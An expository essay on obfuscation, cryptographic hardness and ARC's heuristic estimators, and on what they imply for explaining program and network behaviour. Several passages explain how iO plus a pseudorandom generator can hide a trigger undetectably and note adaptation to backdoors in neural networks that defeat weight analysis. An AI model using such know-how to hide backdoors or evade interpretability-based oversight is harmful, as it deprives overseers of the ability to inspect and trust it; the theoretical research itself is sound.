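C<sub>y</sub> visibly compares a result with a fixed string, so a reader at least knows what to look for. Obfuscation removes that clue by rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but no longer shows how. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues note in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing* (2024) that programmers have used obfuscation tools for decades to prevent copying. These tools change things like instructions, variable names and patterns of memory access. They have no formal guarantee, and attackers have always broken them eventually.

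The most ambitious formal goal is a "virtual black box", meaning obfuscated code that is no more useful than the ability to run the program on chosen inputs and see its outputs. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. Their proof uses two programs. One returns a secret β when its input is a password α, and 0 otherwise. The other takes a program's code as input, runs that code on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β.

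Someone who can run both programs but can't see their code can't tell the password program from one that always returns 0. They would have to guess α or write their own code that returns β on α. Someone who has the code can give the password program's code to the other program, which then returns 1. This works however thoroughly an obfuscator has rewritten the password program, because the rewritten code still returns β on α. Barak and colleagues then combined the two programs into one that no obfuscator can turn into a black box.

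So reading code can reveal something that running it never would, at least for programs built for the purpose. Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, which is now the standard one. An obfuscator O takes a program P and some random bits r, and produces a new program O(P; r). It achieves indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) if

- O(P; r) gives the same output as P on every input,
- O is efficient, which also keeps O(P; r) from being vastly larger than P, and
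- for any two programs of equal size that give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated forms apart noticeably better than by guessing.

Although this definition doesn't name anything that O has to hide, Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum pointed out in 2007 that iO hides anything that any other rewriting of similar size could hide. Suppose P′ is a clever rewriting of P that keeps some fact secret. If we add useless instructions to P until it is as long as P′, the two programs have the same size and behaviour, so their obfuscated forms look the same. Anyone with P′ could obfuscate it themselves, so the obfuscated form of P′ can't reveal the secret, and neither can the obfuscated form of P.

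### A hidden trigger

Together, iO and a pseudorandom generator can hide whether a program ever outputs 1. Let Z be a program of the same size as C<sub>y</sub> that always outputs 0.

If y comes from coin flips, C<sub>y</sub> almost certainly outputs 0 on every seed, as Z does, so no efficient test can tell obfuscated C<sub>y</sub> from obfuscated Z. If y instead comes from a secret seed, a test that detected the change would break G, because anyone could take a string y, build C<sub>y</sub>, obfuscate it and run the test. So no efficient test can distinguish obfuscated Z, which never outputs 1, from an obfuscated program that outputs 1 on a seed known only to its maker. Researchers have adapted ideas like this to hide backdoors in neural networks.

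An efficient estimator is one such test, so without advice it must give nearly the same range of estimates for both programs. The argument also limits the search for explanations. Suppose an efficient search could find a proof that obfuscated Z always outputs 0. The same search would have to fail on the program with the trigger, because that program does not always output 0 and so no valid proof exists. Whether the search succeeded would then reveal which program it had received, which is impossible. So any efficient search must fail on almost every obfuscated copy of Z, even though each copy has a reasonably short proof that it always outputs 0.

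Searching for heuristic arguments instead of proofs doesn't avoid this problem. The search could return an argument for both programs, since a false claim can have a plausible heuristic argument. But if the search result raises the probability an estimator assigns to Z being harmless, it must usually also raise that probability for the program with the trigger.

### Why the explanation still exists

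The proof about Z that the search can't find consists of what the obfuscator started with. The same is true of obfuscated programs in general. Suppose P behaves in some striking way and π is a good explanation of that behaviour. Then P, π and the random bits r together explain the obfuscated program Q = O(P; r). A verifier can use them as follows:

1. Run O on P with the random bits r, and check that the result is identical to Q.
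2. Conclude that Q and P give the same output on every input, since O never changes a program's behaviour.
3. Use π to explain what P does.

The proof that O preserves behaviour is the same for every program, so it adds only a fixed length. P is normally shorter than Q, and π is short if P had a short explanation. The random bits r could be longer than Q, but an obfuscator can avoid this by generating them from a short seed with a pseudorandom generator. If it doesn't, this particular explanation might not count as short by ARC's definition, though its length would still be at most a fixed power of the size of P and π.

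Surprising behaviour in an obfuscated program therefore still has a reason, but the obfuscation separates the program from the information that explains it. The person who ran the obfuscator has everything the verifier needs, while someone who receives only Q may have no feasible way to get it.

ARC accepts that if somebody could obfuscate a model's weights like this, mechanistic analysis of the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. It hopes to avoid the problem by watching training and recording structure as it appears. ARC says that iO hides everything about an algorithm except its input-output behaviour. This is accurate if "behaviour" means the output for every possible input, including triggers that no feasible amount of testing would reveal. Hiding such a trigger requires the pseudorandom generator as well as iO.

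These are worst-case results about deliberately obfuscated programs. Ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything, and the theorems don't show that it produces obfuscated networks.

### Building an obfuscator

For more than a decade after the 2001 paper, cryptographers could obfuscate only a few simple kinds of program, such as one that checks a password. In 2013, Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate method for obfuscating all programs. In the early designs, the obfuscated program typically follows each instruction of the original but works on encoded values. Canetti and colleagues report that the security analyses of these designs were always incomplete, and that explicit attacks broke many versions.

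Later designs store a large collection of scrambled programs in compressed form, each of which works for only one input. To run the obfuscated program on an input, a user unpacks the scrambled program for that input and runs it. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai used this approach to build the first iO with a security proof from relatively well-understood assumptions. The proof requires four problems to be hard:

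- **Learning with errors (LWE).** Someone picks a secret list of numbers and publishes many random linear equations about it, each with a small error added. Without the errors, school algebra would recover the secret. With them, the equations should look random.
- **Learning parity with noise, over large number systems.** This is similar, except that most of the equations are exactly right and a small fraction are completely wrong.
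- **A problem about elliptic curves.** These curves give a kind of arithmetic in which multiplying a point by a secret number is easy and recovering the number seems hard. Jain, Lin and Sahai need curves with an extra operation called a pairing. Given a point P and its multiples aP and bP, it should be infeasible to tell abP from a random point.
- **A very simple pseudorandom generator.** Each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, yet the output is much longer than the seed.

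All four must hold in a strong form. For some constant c greater than 0, even attacks that take 2<sup>n<sup>c</sup></sup> steps must fail, where n is the size of the problem. Jain, Lin and Sahai later found a version that doesn't need LWE. A large quantum computer would break both versions, because it could solve the elliptic curve problem with an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994.

This makes iO plausible in theory, but Canetti and colleagues describe the extra time and memory it needs as prohibitive, so nobody is likely to hide a large network this way soon. For an adversary with limited resources, this overhead is currently a stronger obstacle than anything in the theory.

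### Obfuscation from random reversible circuits

Canetti and colleagues propose a more efficient method that uses reversible circuits instead of elliptic curves or noisy equations. The gates in a reversible circuit never destroy information. The circuit has a fixed number of wires, each carrying a bit. Depending on the bits on two wires, each gate either flips the bit on a third wire or leaves it unchanged. Applying the same gate twice restores the original bits, so running all of a circuit's gates in order and then again in reverse order returns every input unchanged.

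Such a circuit is easy to explain while the mirror image is visible. Suppose someone repeatedly replaces a few neighbouring gates with different gates that have the same combined effect. Each replacement is easy to check because it involves only a few wires. After enough random replacements, the mirror image should be impossible to recognise, although the list of replacements still explains why the circuit does nothing. Canetti and colleagues compare this mixing to the way heat erases the arrangement of a physical system.

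They divide the task into two parts. The first is to find an obfuscator that works for random circuits of limited length, which is a weaker goal than iO. The second is to use that obfuscator on any circuit by obfuscating small pieces and joining the results. They prove that the joined circuit is secure if the first part works and a new assumption holds. They have candidate methods for the first part, with arguments but no proof that these methods are secure.

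The new assumption builds on a conjecture by Gowers, the mathematician behind the no-coincidence principle. In 1996, Gowers proved that long enough random reversible circuits behave like random rearrangements of their inputs when one examines only a limited number of inputs at once. He also implicitly conjectured that an efficient observer who can only run such circuits cannot tell those of moderate length from completely random rearrangements.

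Canetti and colleagues rely on a similar assumption for observers who can also see the gates. They compare two ways of randomizing a circuit that consists of a part A followed by a part B. The first is to choose a long circuit at random from all those with the same behaviour. The second is to join two long random circuits, one that does A and then some random scrambling R, and one that undoes R and then does B. They assume that no efficient observer can tell the two results apart. If so, a long random version of a circuit reveals almost nothing about what happens at any point in the middle.

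If this is right, an obfuscated circuit has the same number of wires as the original, and for a fixed number of wires and level of security, its number of gates grows only in proportion to the original number. But Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption might be false without anyone being able to show it efficiently, because there is no known way to generate the random circuits it describes. There is also no feasible way to be sure that a given circuit returns every input unchanged. ARC later used random reversible circuits as a test case for its conjecture about explanations.

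This proposal matters here mainly because it rests on different mathematics from elliptic curves and lattices, so an attack on either wouldn't necessarily affect it. But it has had much less scrutiny than either.

### The assumptions in December 2026

The pseudorandom generator example needs only one-way functions to exist, while the hidden trigger also needs iO. No one has proved that either exists. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) points out that there are essentially no problems that anyone has proved hard in the way cryptography needs. These limits are therefore conditional, unlike those of Gödel and Turing.

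The AES version of G remains unbroken. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack that researchers at the AI company found using one of its models. The attack works on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher, and it affects no system in use.

A more dramatic result concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether some setting of true-or-false variables satisfies a long list of conditions with three variables each. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps for some fixed c above 0, where n is the number of variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes about

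$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. It also counts the solutions, so it gives the exact probability that a random setting satisfies all the conditions. That is the kind of quantity a heuristic estimator tries to guess.

The algorithm doesn't help find an AES seed, because turning C<sub>y</sub> into a 3-SAT problem normally adds a variable for each gate, which gives tens of thousands of variables in place of 128 seed bits. The algorithm does apply directly to the very simple generator that Jain, Lin and Sahai need, because each output bit gives a condition on just a few seed bits. But their proof only requires that attacks of 2<sup>n<sup>c</sup></sup> steps fail for some fixed c, which could be far below 1. The new algorithm takes more steps than that for every c below 1 once n is large enough. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the algorithm is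 just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and conditions, which includes any input that could fit in a computer.

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and LWE amounts to finding a grid point near a given target. Many practical systems run faster by using lattices with extra algebraic structure. A group of cryptographers assessed a set of Anthropic's findings on lattices with and without this structure in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main finding is a quantum algorithm for some structured lattices. For a fixed number of structured components, each of size n, it takes about n<sup>log n</sup> steps.

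That is a far larger theoretical improvement than the 3-SAT algorithm. If n is a million and we ignore constants in the exponent, n<sup>log n</sup> is about 2<sup>400</sup>, while an attack with the exponent n/ln ln n would take about 2<sup>381,000</sup> steps. A security proof of the kind Jain, Lin and Sahai gave would not work if an attack took only n<sup>log n</sup> steps, whatever the value of c.

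However, their LWE assumption uses unstructured lattices, and Anthropic found no better attack on those. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure, and other parts of the work strengthen the theory behind them. Even for the structured standards now in use, the new attack would take far more than 2<sup>1,000</sup> quantum operations at the smallest sizes. CIRG expects improvements to the attack, but it isn't clear whether they will make any practical system easier to break.

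A smaller advance against unstructured LWE came in September, when *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gave an algorithm whose running time has an exponent proportional to n/ln ln n for certain sizes of error and modulus. This is slightly faster than exponential time, but again far slower than 2<sup>n<sup>c</sup></sup> for any c below 1. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) uses the 3-SAT result to derive a similar attack on structured versions of LWE, which has no advantage at any realistic size. ChatGPT wrote the derivation with much prompting from Smart. None of these results concerns learning parity with noise.

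Elliptic curves are the weakest point. kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* (2026) that, after the 3-SAT result, researchers in Bochum published a subexponential algorithm for recovering the secret multiplier on elliptic curves. That alone doesn't undermine Jain, Lin and Sahai's assumption, which allows for subexponential attacks because curves with pairings have had them since the 1990s.

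The announcement of 5 December is harder to interpret. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported that both companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses have nothing to do with the lattice papers and don't affect the new US standards for resisting quantum computers. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, had inferred from official US advice three days earlier that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

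If that inference is right, the effect on iO depends on details that the companies are withholding. A method that makes today's curves a trillion times easier to attack could leave the assumption of Jain, Lin and Sahai intact, because the assumption is about how difficulty grows with size. The assumption would be false if the method were efficient at every size and also worked on curves with pairings, and their proof would no longer show that their construction is secure. Other candidates for iO would remain, but they rest on less tested assumptions.

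### What would remove the limit

An attack on one scheme makes one kind of structure easier to find. If somebody broke AES completely, an estimator could use the attack to recover the seed behind y, and C<sub>y</sub> would no longer be an example of an explanation that cannot be found. But anyone could rebuild the example with another generator, or by XORing the outputs of several generators with independent seeds, which is secure as long as any one of them is.

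In the 1980s, Leonid Levin described a specific function that is one-way if any function is. Roughly, it treats part of its input as a short program and runs that program on the rest for a limited time. If some short program computes a one-way function, a random input has a reasonable chance of containing it. So the general limit holds unless every candidate turns out not to be one-way, including those nobody has thought of.

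The limit from obfuscation could fall while the one from pseudorandom generators remained. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks AI's skill at finding attacks has arrived at a good time for cryptography, unless AI undermines every hard problem or "we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt". Minicrypt is Russell Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly, does not. iO could not exist in that world, because iO and a one-way function would together make public-key cryptography possible. One could publish an obfuscated program that encrypts messages with a secret key inside it, and strangers could use the program without learning the key. Sahai and Brent Waters proved in 2013 that this old idea works.

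In Minicrypt, nobody could obfuscate every program, but still no efficient estimator could determine whether C<sub>y</sub> has a seed, because that example needs only one-way functions. Conversely, iO without one-way functions would hide very little. If P equalled NP, every NP problem would have an efficient solution, and there would be a perfect obfuscator that replaces each program with the alphabetically first program of the same size and behaviour. But an efficient search could then also find any short explanation that a program can check quickly.

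The limit would weaken considerably if one-way functions didn't exist, whether or not P equals NP. An obfuscator applied to a known set of programs and a training run with known data are examples of efficient processes that turn random bits into a finished program. Without one-way functions, for any such process, an efficient algorithm could take most of the finished programs and find random bits that would have produced them, at least for infinitely many program sizes. Nothing found in 2026 comes close to this. Solving all NP problems in subexponential time would require a much faster method for 3-SAT than OpenAI's, as Computational Complexity notes, and even subexponential time is far from efficient.

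## 2022 to 2024: formal estimators and misleading arguments

Cryptography limits the search for heuristic arguments, but even after an argument is found, a program has to turn it into an estimate. Between 2022 and 2024, ARC tried to define such a program. This proved difficult even for arguments that were easy to find, partly because some of the computations were hard and partly because of the definitions ARC chose.

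### Six properties

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues had no satisfactory estimator to offer. They instead listed six properties that one should have, for any quantities X and Y and any set S of arguments:

- *Constants.* The estimate of a fixed number is that number.
- *Linearity.* The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- *Respect for proofs.* Anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever else is in S.
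- *Irrelevant arguments.* Adding an argument that has nothing to do with X leaves the estimate of X unchanged.
- *Repetition and order.* Repeating or rearranging the arguments makes no difference.
- *Presumption of independence.* If S gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

Two of these properties are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think". Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they didn't think having all six would guarantee that an estimator was reasonable.

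Some of these properties are easy to satisfy. One crude estimator accepts proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the tightest ones. It respects proofs, but it isn't linear. Suppose A and B are complicated quantities that each equal 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator returns 1/2 for AB, although independence suggests 1/4. It also returns 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these four products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so they add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2.

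A good estimator must also accept good arguments. Christiano and colleagues proposed collecting many informal arguments, like the one for twin primes, each with the estimate it supports. Some formal version of each argument should bring the estimator's output close to that estimate and keep it there, even if someone adds misleading arguments. An estimator could pass a public test if its code contained the answers, so they planned to keep a large private set of examples.

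### From a small circuit to cumulant propagation

The small circuit that the simplest estimator gets wrong shows what an argument has to supply. It has three input bits and outputs 1 on only two of the eight possible inputs, 100 and 001. One way to build such a circuit uses three first-layer gates:

- an OR gate that outputs 1 if the first or second input is 1,
- an OR gate that outputs 1 if the second or third input is 1, and
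- an XOR gate that outputs 1 if the first and third inputs differ.

One AND gate then combines the outputs of the first OR gate and the XOR gate, and another combines the outputs of the second OR gate and the same XOR gate. The circuit outputs 1 if the two AND gates have different outputs.

If we treat the inputs to every gate as unrelated, the OR gates output 1 with probability 3/4, the XOR gate with probability 1/2, and each AND gate with probability 3/8, which leads to the earlier estimate of 30/64. Checking all eight inputs shows that 3/8 is exactly right for each AND gate. But both output 1 together on two inputs, a probability of 16/64, where independence predicts 9/64. The probability that exactly one of them outputs 1 is therefore

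$$\tfrac{3}{8} + \tfrac{3}{8} - 2\cdot\tfrac{2}{8} = \tfrac{2}{8}.$$

So a single fact about one pair of gates is enough to correct the estimate.

Cumulant propagation is an estimator whose arguments list the relationships worth tracking. Christiano and colleagues defined it for arithmetic circuits, whose gates add or multiply real numbers. The circuit's inputs are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The simplest version tracks only the mean of each gate, adding the input means at addition gates and multiplying them at multiplication gates. Adding is always right, but multiplying is right only if the gate's inputs are uncorrelated. For example, if a gate multiplies a circuit input z by itself, the estimate is 0, while the true mean of z<sup>2</sup> is 1.

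Tracking covariances fixes this. The covariance of X and Y is the mean of XY minus the product of their means, so it gives the mean of a product exactly. However, the covariance of XY with some third quantity Z depends on how all three vary together. Cumulants extend the idea to larger groups. The cumulant of one quantity is its mean, the cumulant of two is their covariance, and the cumulant of three is

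$$\kappa(X,Y,Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mu_X)(Y-\mu_Y)(Z-\mu_Z)\big],$$

where μ<sub>X</sub>, μ<sub>Y</sub> and μ<sub>Z</sub> are the three means. This is the part of the three-way relationship that the means and pairs don't already account for. In general, the mean of a product is a sum over all the ways of dividing its factors into groups, where each division contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. A cumulant is zero if the quantities in it split into two independent sets. A natural version of the presumption of independence is therefore to treat every cumulant as zero until an argument says to calculate it.

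An argument is then a list of groups of gates. The algorithm goes through the circuit in order and calculates each listed cumulant from earlier ones, using zero for any it needs that isn't on the list. To combine several arguments, it merges their lists. (ARC later returned to this method for networks with random weights.)

### Estimates below zero

Cumulant propagation has all the desired properties except respect for proofs. Suppose that X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, that X and Y have covariance 0.9, and that Y and Z do too. If the pair X and Z isn't on the list, the algorithm uses 0 for its covariance and gets

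$$\tilde{\mathbb{E}}\left[(X - 2Y + Z)^2\right] = 6 - 3.6 - 3.6 + 0 = -1.2.$$

The average of a square can't be negative. The mistake is using 0 for the missing covariance between X and Z, because if X stays close to Y and Y stays close to Z, then X and Z must be related. A guess of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 would give an average of 0.42.

The algorithm can also estimate probabilities below 0 or above 1. To run it on a logic circuit, one rewrites AND as multiplication and NOT as subtraction from 1. A bit b equals its own square, so the probability that b is 1 is the average of b². Likewise, the probability that b is 0 is the average of (1 − b)². If estimates of squares can be negative, the estimate of either probability can fall below 0, which puts the other above 1. Christiano and colleagues report such estimates for logic circuits and think this failure is closely connected to the negative estimates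 of squares.

Replacing every negative estimate with 0 would hide the problem and discard the information that went into the estimate. It would also break linearity, because the separate terms above still add up to −1.2.

For pairs, one can avoid negative estimates by tracking every covariance, which takes time proportional to the square of the number of gates. That failure comes from the rule for filling gaps and not from any computational barrier. Larger groups are harder. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100, its third and fifth cumulants are 0, and the sixth is missing. Then the mean of X<sup>4</sup> is 103, and if the sixth cumulant is 0, the mean of X<sup>6</sup> is 1,515. This gives

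$$\tilde{\mathbb{E}}\left[(100X - X^3)^2\right] = 10{,}000 - 20{,}600 + 1{,}515 = -9{,}085.$$

(Christiano and colleagues give −8,485, because they use 100 for the mean of X<sup>4</sup>.) In any real distribution with these values, the mean of X<sup>6</sup> is at least 103<sup>2</sup>, or 10,609.

A standard way to fill such gaps is to choose the most random distribution that fits the known values, but here no such distribution exists. Mixing in ever rarer and larger values brings the randomness arbitrarily close to that of a bell curve, while the sixth cumulant grows without limit. In other cases a most random distribution exists, but Christiano and colleagues don't know how to approximate the resulting guess efficiently. Nobody has shown that an efficient approximation is impossible, so the obstacle could be either computational hardness or a poor choice of rule.

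### Where obfuscation and Löb's theorem come in

A program that runs a circuit on random inputs and reports the average also fits the definition of a heuristic estimator. Appendix B of the 2022 paper tries to explain why such a program is not the intended kind of estimator. A program that chose its test inputs with a pseudorandom function would involve no chance but would still show nothing about why the circuit behaves as it does, so randomness is not the difference.

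The appendix distinguishes two ways of learning from examples. Suppose a sum has 2<sup>256</sup> terms, each with a default estimate of 0, and the first 1,000 terms computed all equal 7. Someone who treats these as a sample would infer that the other terms are probably similar and estimate the total at 7 × 2<sup>256</sup>. A deductive estimator replaces only the 1,000 default estimates with the computed values, so its estimate of the total rises from 0 to 7,000. This deductive step is valid however the terms were chosen, while the inference from a sample is reasonable only if they are representative.

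This appendix also uses obfuscation as an illustration. Sampling gives the same answer for an obfuscated circuit as for the original, whereas an efficient search for a proof that the circuit always outputs 1 would have to undo the obfuscation. A footnote supports this with "punctured programming", a technique for undetectably changing a program at a single input. The argument resembles the one about the hidden trigger, with a one-way function g in place of the pseudorandom generator. The altered circuit outputs 0 on an input z only if g maps the string 0z to all zeros. Whether the circuit ever outputs 0 therefore depends on whether the string that g maps to all zeros starts with 0 or 1, and someone who can't invert g can't tell. The sketch needs slightly more than a one-way function, because exactly one string must map to all zeros and its first bit must be hard to guess.

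The appendices use punctured programming only in this footnote. Löb's theorem appears only in Appendix C, in the discussion of whether an estimator could trust its own arguments enough to accept that ZFC is consistent. Appendix E, on misleading arguments, uses neither obfuscation nor Löb's theorem.

### A conjecture that every truth is plausible

Appendix C presents what Christiano and colleagues call a strong conjecture, that every true mathematical sentence has a deductive heuristic argument for its plausibility. In their definition, a sentence φ is plausible to an estimator if

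$$\inf_{S}\ \sup_{S' \supseteq S}\ \tilde{\mathbb{E}}(\varphi, S') > 0.$$

We can read this as a contest in which a critic presents any finite set S of arguments to lower the estimate, and a defender then adds more arguments to raise it. The sentence is plausible if there is some fixed level above zero that the defender can always reach. An estimator is sound if every true sentence is plausible under it.

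Staying above zero is a demanding requirement for claims about all whole numbers. If a property had an independent 99% chance of holding for each number, its chance of holding for the first 10,000 would be about 2 in 10<sup>44</sup>, and its chance of holding for all of them would be zero. So for every computable property that holds for all numbers, the conjecture requires an argument that exceptions become rare very quickly.

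The evidence for the conjecture comes from mathematical experience. In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that, when divided by 4, primes leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Many decades passed before anyone recognised a heuristic explanation. The square of every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, so if primes and their powers together are split evenly between the two remainders, the primes alone must leave 3 more often. Christiano and colleagues think most well-studied regularities now have an adequate explanation of this kind. They also sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for over 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking this figure too seriously, partly because nobody knows how often one can find an equally convincing argument for something false.

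Christiano and colleagues note that an estimator can be sound for uninteresting reasons. It might always follow the longest argument, which lets the defender win every time. It might accept a long list of confirmed cases as evidence, or always allow for an undiscovered reason that doesn't exist. The conjecture is therefore interesting only for deductive estimators that also have the other desired properties, and nobody has defined "deductive" or built such an estimator. They expect that soundness would be difficult or impossible to prove for any interesting estimator, because a proof would have to rule out grand coincidences throughout mathematics. They leave open whether consistency statements are exceptions. They don't require every truth to become certain, which a diagonal argument shows is impossible.

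The test also depends on the defender speaking last. If the critic spoke last, some true sentences would fail, because a critic can mislead an estimator using only correct calculations.

### Misleading selections of true facts

Appendix E gives a series of increasingly severe examples. They all use a complicated function f whose values look random, so the only way to learn a value is to calculate it. Each argument calculates one value correctly.

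The mildest case is a finite sum for which an advocate submits only the terms that equal +1. A sum of a million terms, each 1 or −1, is typically within a thousand or so of zero, but the positive terms alone bring the estimate to around 500,000. The advocate only has to calculate the terms and leave out half of them, which requires no code-breaking. Even an unbiased search for arguments can make an estimate worse by chance.

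One might hope that the estimate settles down once the estimator has seen enough arguments. Christiano and colleagues show that it need not, using the infinite sum

$$X = \sum_{x=1}^{\infty} \frac{f(x)}{x^{s}},$$

where s is between 1/2 and 1, and f(x) is 1 or −1. With random signs, this sum has a finite value with probability 1. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and so do the negative ones. However many terms the estimator has seen, an advocate can still drive the estimate as high as they like, and an opponent can then drive it as low as they like.

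Debate between two advocates doesn't solve this. Suppose f(x) equals 2 a third of the time and −1 the rest of the time, which still averages 0. One side presents a term with the value 2, the other a term with the value −1, and so on in turn. The low side has twice as many terms available, but each is worth half as much, and taking turns prevents it from using its numbers. The kth term for the high side is at about x = 3k and the kth for the low side at about x = 3k/2, so round k adds roughly

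$$\frac{2}{(3k)^{s}} - \frac{1}{(3k/2)^{s}} = \frac{2 - 2^{s}}{3^{s}}\cdot\frac{1}{k^{s}}.$$

This is positive, and its sum over all rounds is infinite. If s is 2/3, the estimate reaches about 60 after a million rounds, although a typical value of X is within a few units of zero.

The final example is a quantity proven to lie between −1 and 1. Christiano and colleagues take the running totals of the sum with s = 2/3 and random signs, cut off each total at −1 and 1, and ask for the highest level that the totals keep returning to. An advocate can present negative terms that add up to less than −100. The remaining terms have a standard deviation of about 1.9, so they are very unlikely to offset this, and a reasonable estimator should give a value close to −1. An opponent can then present enough positive terms to move the estimate close to 1. The two can alternate forever, so the estimate may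 never converge despite the proven range.

These failures follow from the definition of an estimator, which receives the content of the arguments but no information about how they were chosen. They have little to do with computational hardness. A person who knew that an advocate had looked for the most favourable argument could take into account that the advocate found nothing stronger. Christiano and colleagues think the problem affects only badly behaved quantities, such as sums that are finite only because large positive and negative parts cancel. They say that if it affected arbitrary quantities, it would call their whole project into question. They could not say precisely which quantities are well behaved, so it remains open whether a network's failure rate is one of them.

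### Errors an estimator cannot predict

By 2024, Eric Neyman had found an estimator for logic circuits that was linear and respected proofs. It turns both properties into a set of constraints on its estimates and finds numbers that satisfy them all. But uninformative arguments can change its estimates, so the two properties don't guarantee sensible behaviour. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for a further property that might, and proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

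Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no calculations, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and that of √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. Once all 20 digits have been calculated, the total is 78. Nobody could have known at the start that the estimate would end up lower, because if they had, they should have started with a lower estimate.

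The paper calls the simplest formal version iterated estimation. If S′ is part of a larger set of arguments S, then

$$\tilde{\mathbb{E}}\big(\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(Y, S),\, S'\big) = \tilde{\mathbb{E}}(Y, S').$$

Given only the arguments in S′, the best guess about the later estimate is the current one. This is analogous to the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. A more elaborate version, error orthogonality, adds that the error should be uncorrelated with any other estimate based on some or all of the same arguments.

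Both versions require the estimator to estimate its own output, which causes two problems. A program might satisfy iterated estimation by recognising questions of this form and returning its current estimate, while its other estimates could be unreasonable. The condition also gives little help in designing an estimator, because even its simplest cases involve the estimator's own code.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a property called accuracy, which replaces the outer estimate with an average over many problems. They choose a probability distribution of quantities Y and a predictor X, which is any easily computed number that might be informative about Y. An estimator f is X-accurate if

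$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(Y))\,X\big] = 0.$$

This means that adding a multiple of X to the estimate wouldn't reduce its average squared error. When X = 1, the estimates must be right on average. When X = f, a condition the paper calls self-accuracy, multiplying all the estimates by a constant wouldn't improve them. For example, let Y = 2c<sub>1</sub> + 3c<sub>2</sub>, where c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3c<sub>2</sub> meets both conditions, but it is not c<sub>1</sub>-accurate, because adding 2c<sub>1</sub> would make it equal to Y.

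Linear regression can combine arguments that each produce a predictor. It finds the weighted sum of the predictors with the smallest average squared error, and that sum is accurate for all of them. The paper tests this approach on two problems.

### Products of normal variables

The first problem is to find the average product of n jointly normal variables, which are bell-curve variables that may be correlated, each with mean 0. A theorem from 1918 gives the answer in terms of their covariances. For four variables, with σ<sub>ij</sub> for the covariance of variables i and j, it is

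$$\sigma_{12}\sigma_{34} + \sigma_{13}\sigma_{24} + \sigma_{14}\sigma_{23},$$

with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. With 20 variables there are 654,729,075 such pairings, and the number grows so fast that adding up all the terms soon becomes impractical.

Some large parts of the sum are easy to compute. If we pair 20 variables only within the groups 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and so on, there are 243 pairings, and we can add up their terms by multiplying five expressions like the one above. Each such partial sum is a reasonable estimate of the whole. When the covariances are independent random draws, each is also accurate for itself and right on average.

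The difficulty is in combining two partial sums, because adding them counts any shared pairings twice. If each has N pairings and they share M, regression gives each a weight of N/(N + M), which is 1 if they share nothing and 1/2 if they are identical. But Christiano and colleagues proved that calculating M is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. Their proof turns a 3-SAT problem into two partial sums. The first has one pairing for every setting of the variables, and the second has one for every combination of ways to satisfy the separate conditions. The shared pairings correspond exactly to the settings that satisfy all the conditions at once. OpenAI's 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT can also count solutions, but it is far from efficient, so it doesn't make M easy to calculate.

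Computational hardness causes this failure, but the result covers only merges that are weighted sums. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no efficient merge of any kind is accurate. They also found an approximate method that draws random pairings from one partial sum and checks how many belong to the other. It works well unless the partial sums are nearly redundant. For example, it can take exponentially long if two exponentially large sets differ by a single pairing. A different kind of regression would probably be faster, but they expect it to lose self-accuracy. It is not known whether any efficient method approximately meets all the conditions.

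### Permanents

The permanent of a square grid of numbers is the sum of all products that use one number from each row and each column. Calculating it exactly is also #P-hard, but this alone doesn't count against an estimator, because an estimator only has to make good use of the arguments it receives.

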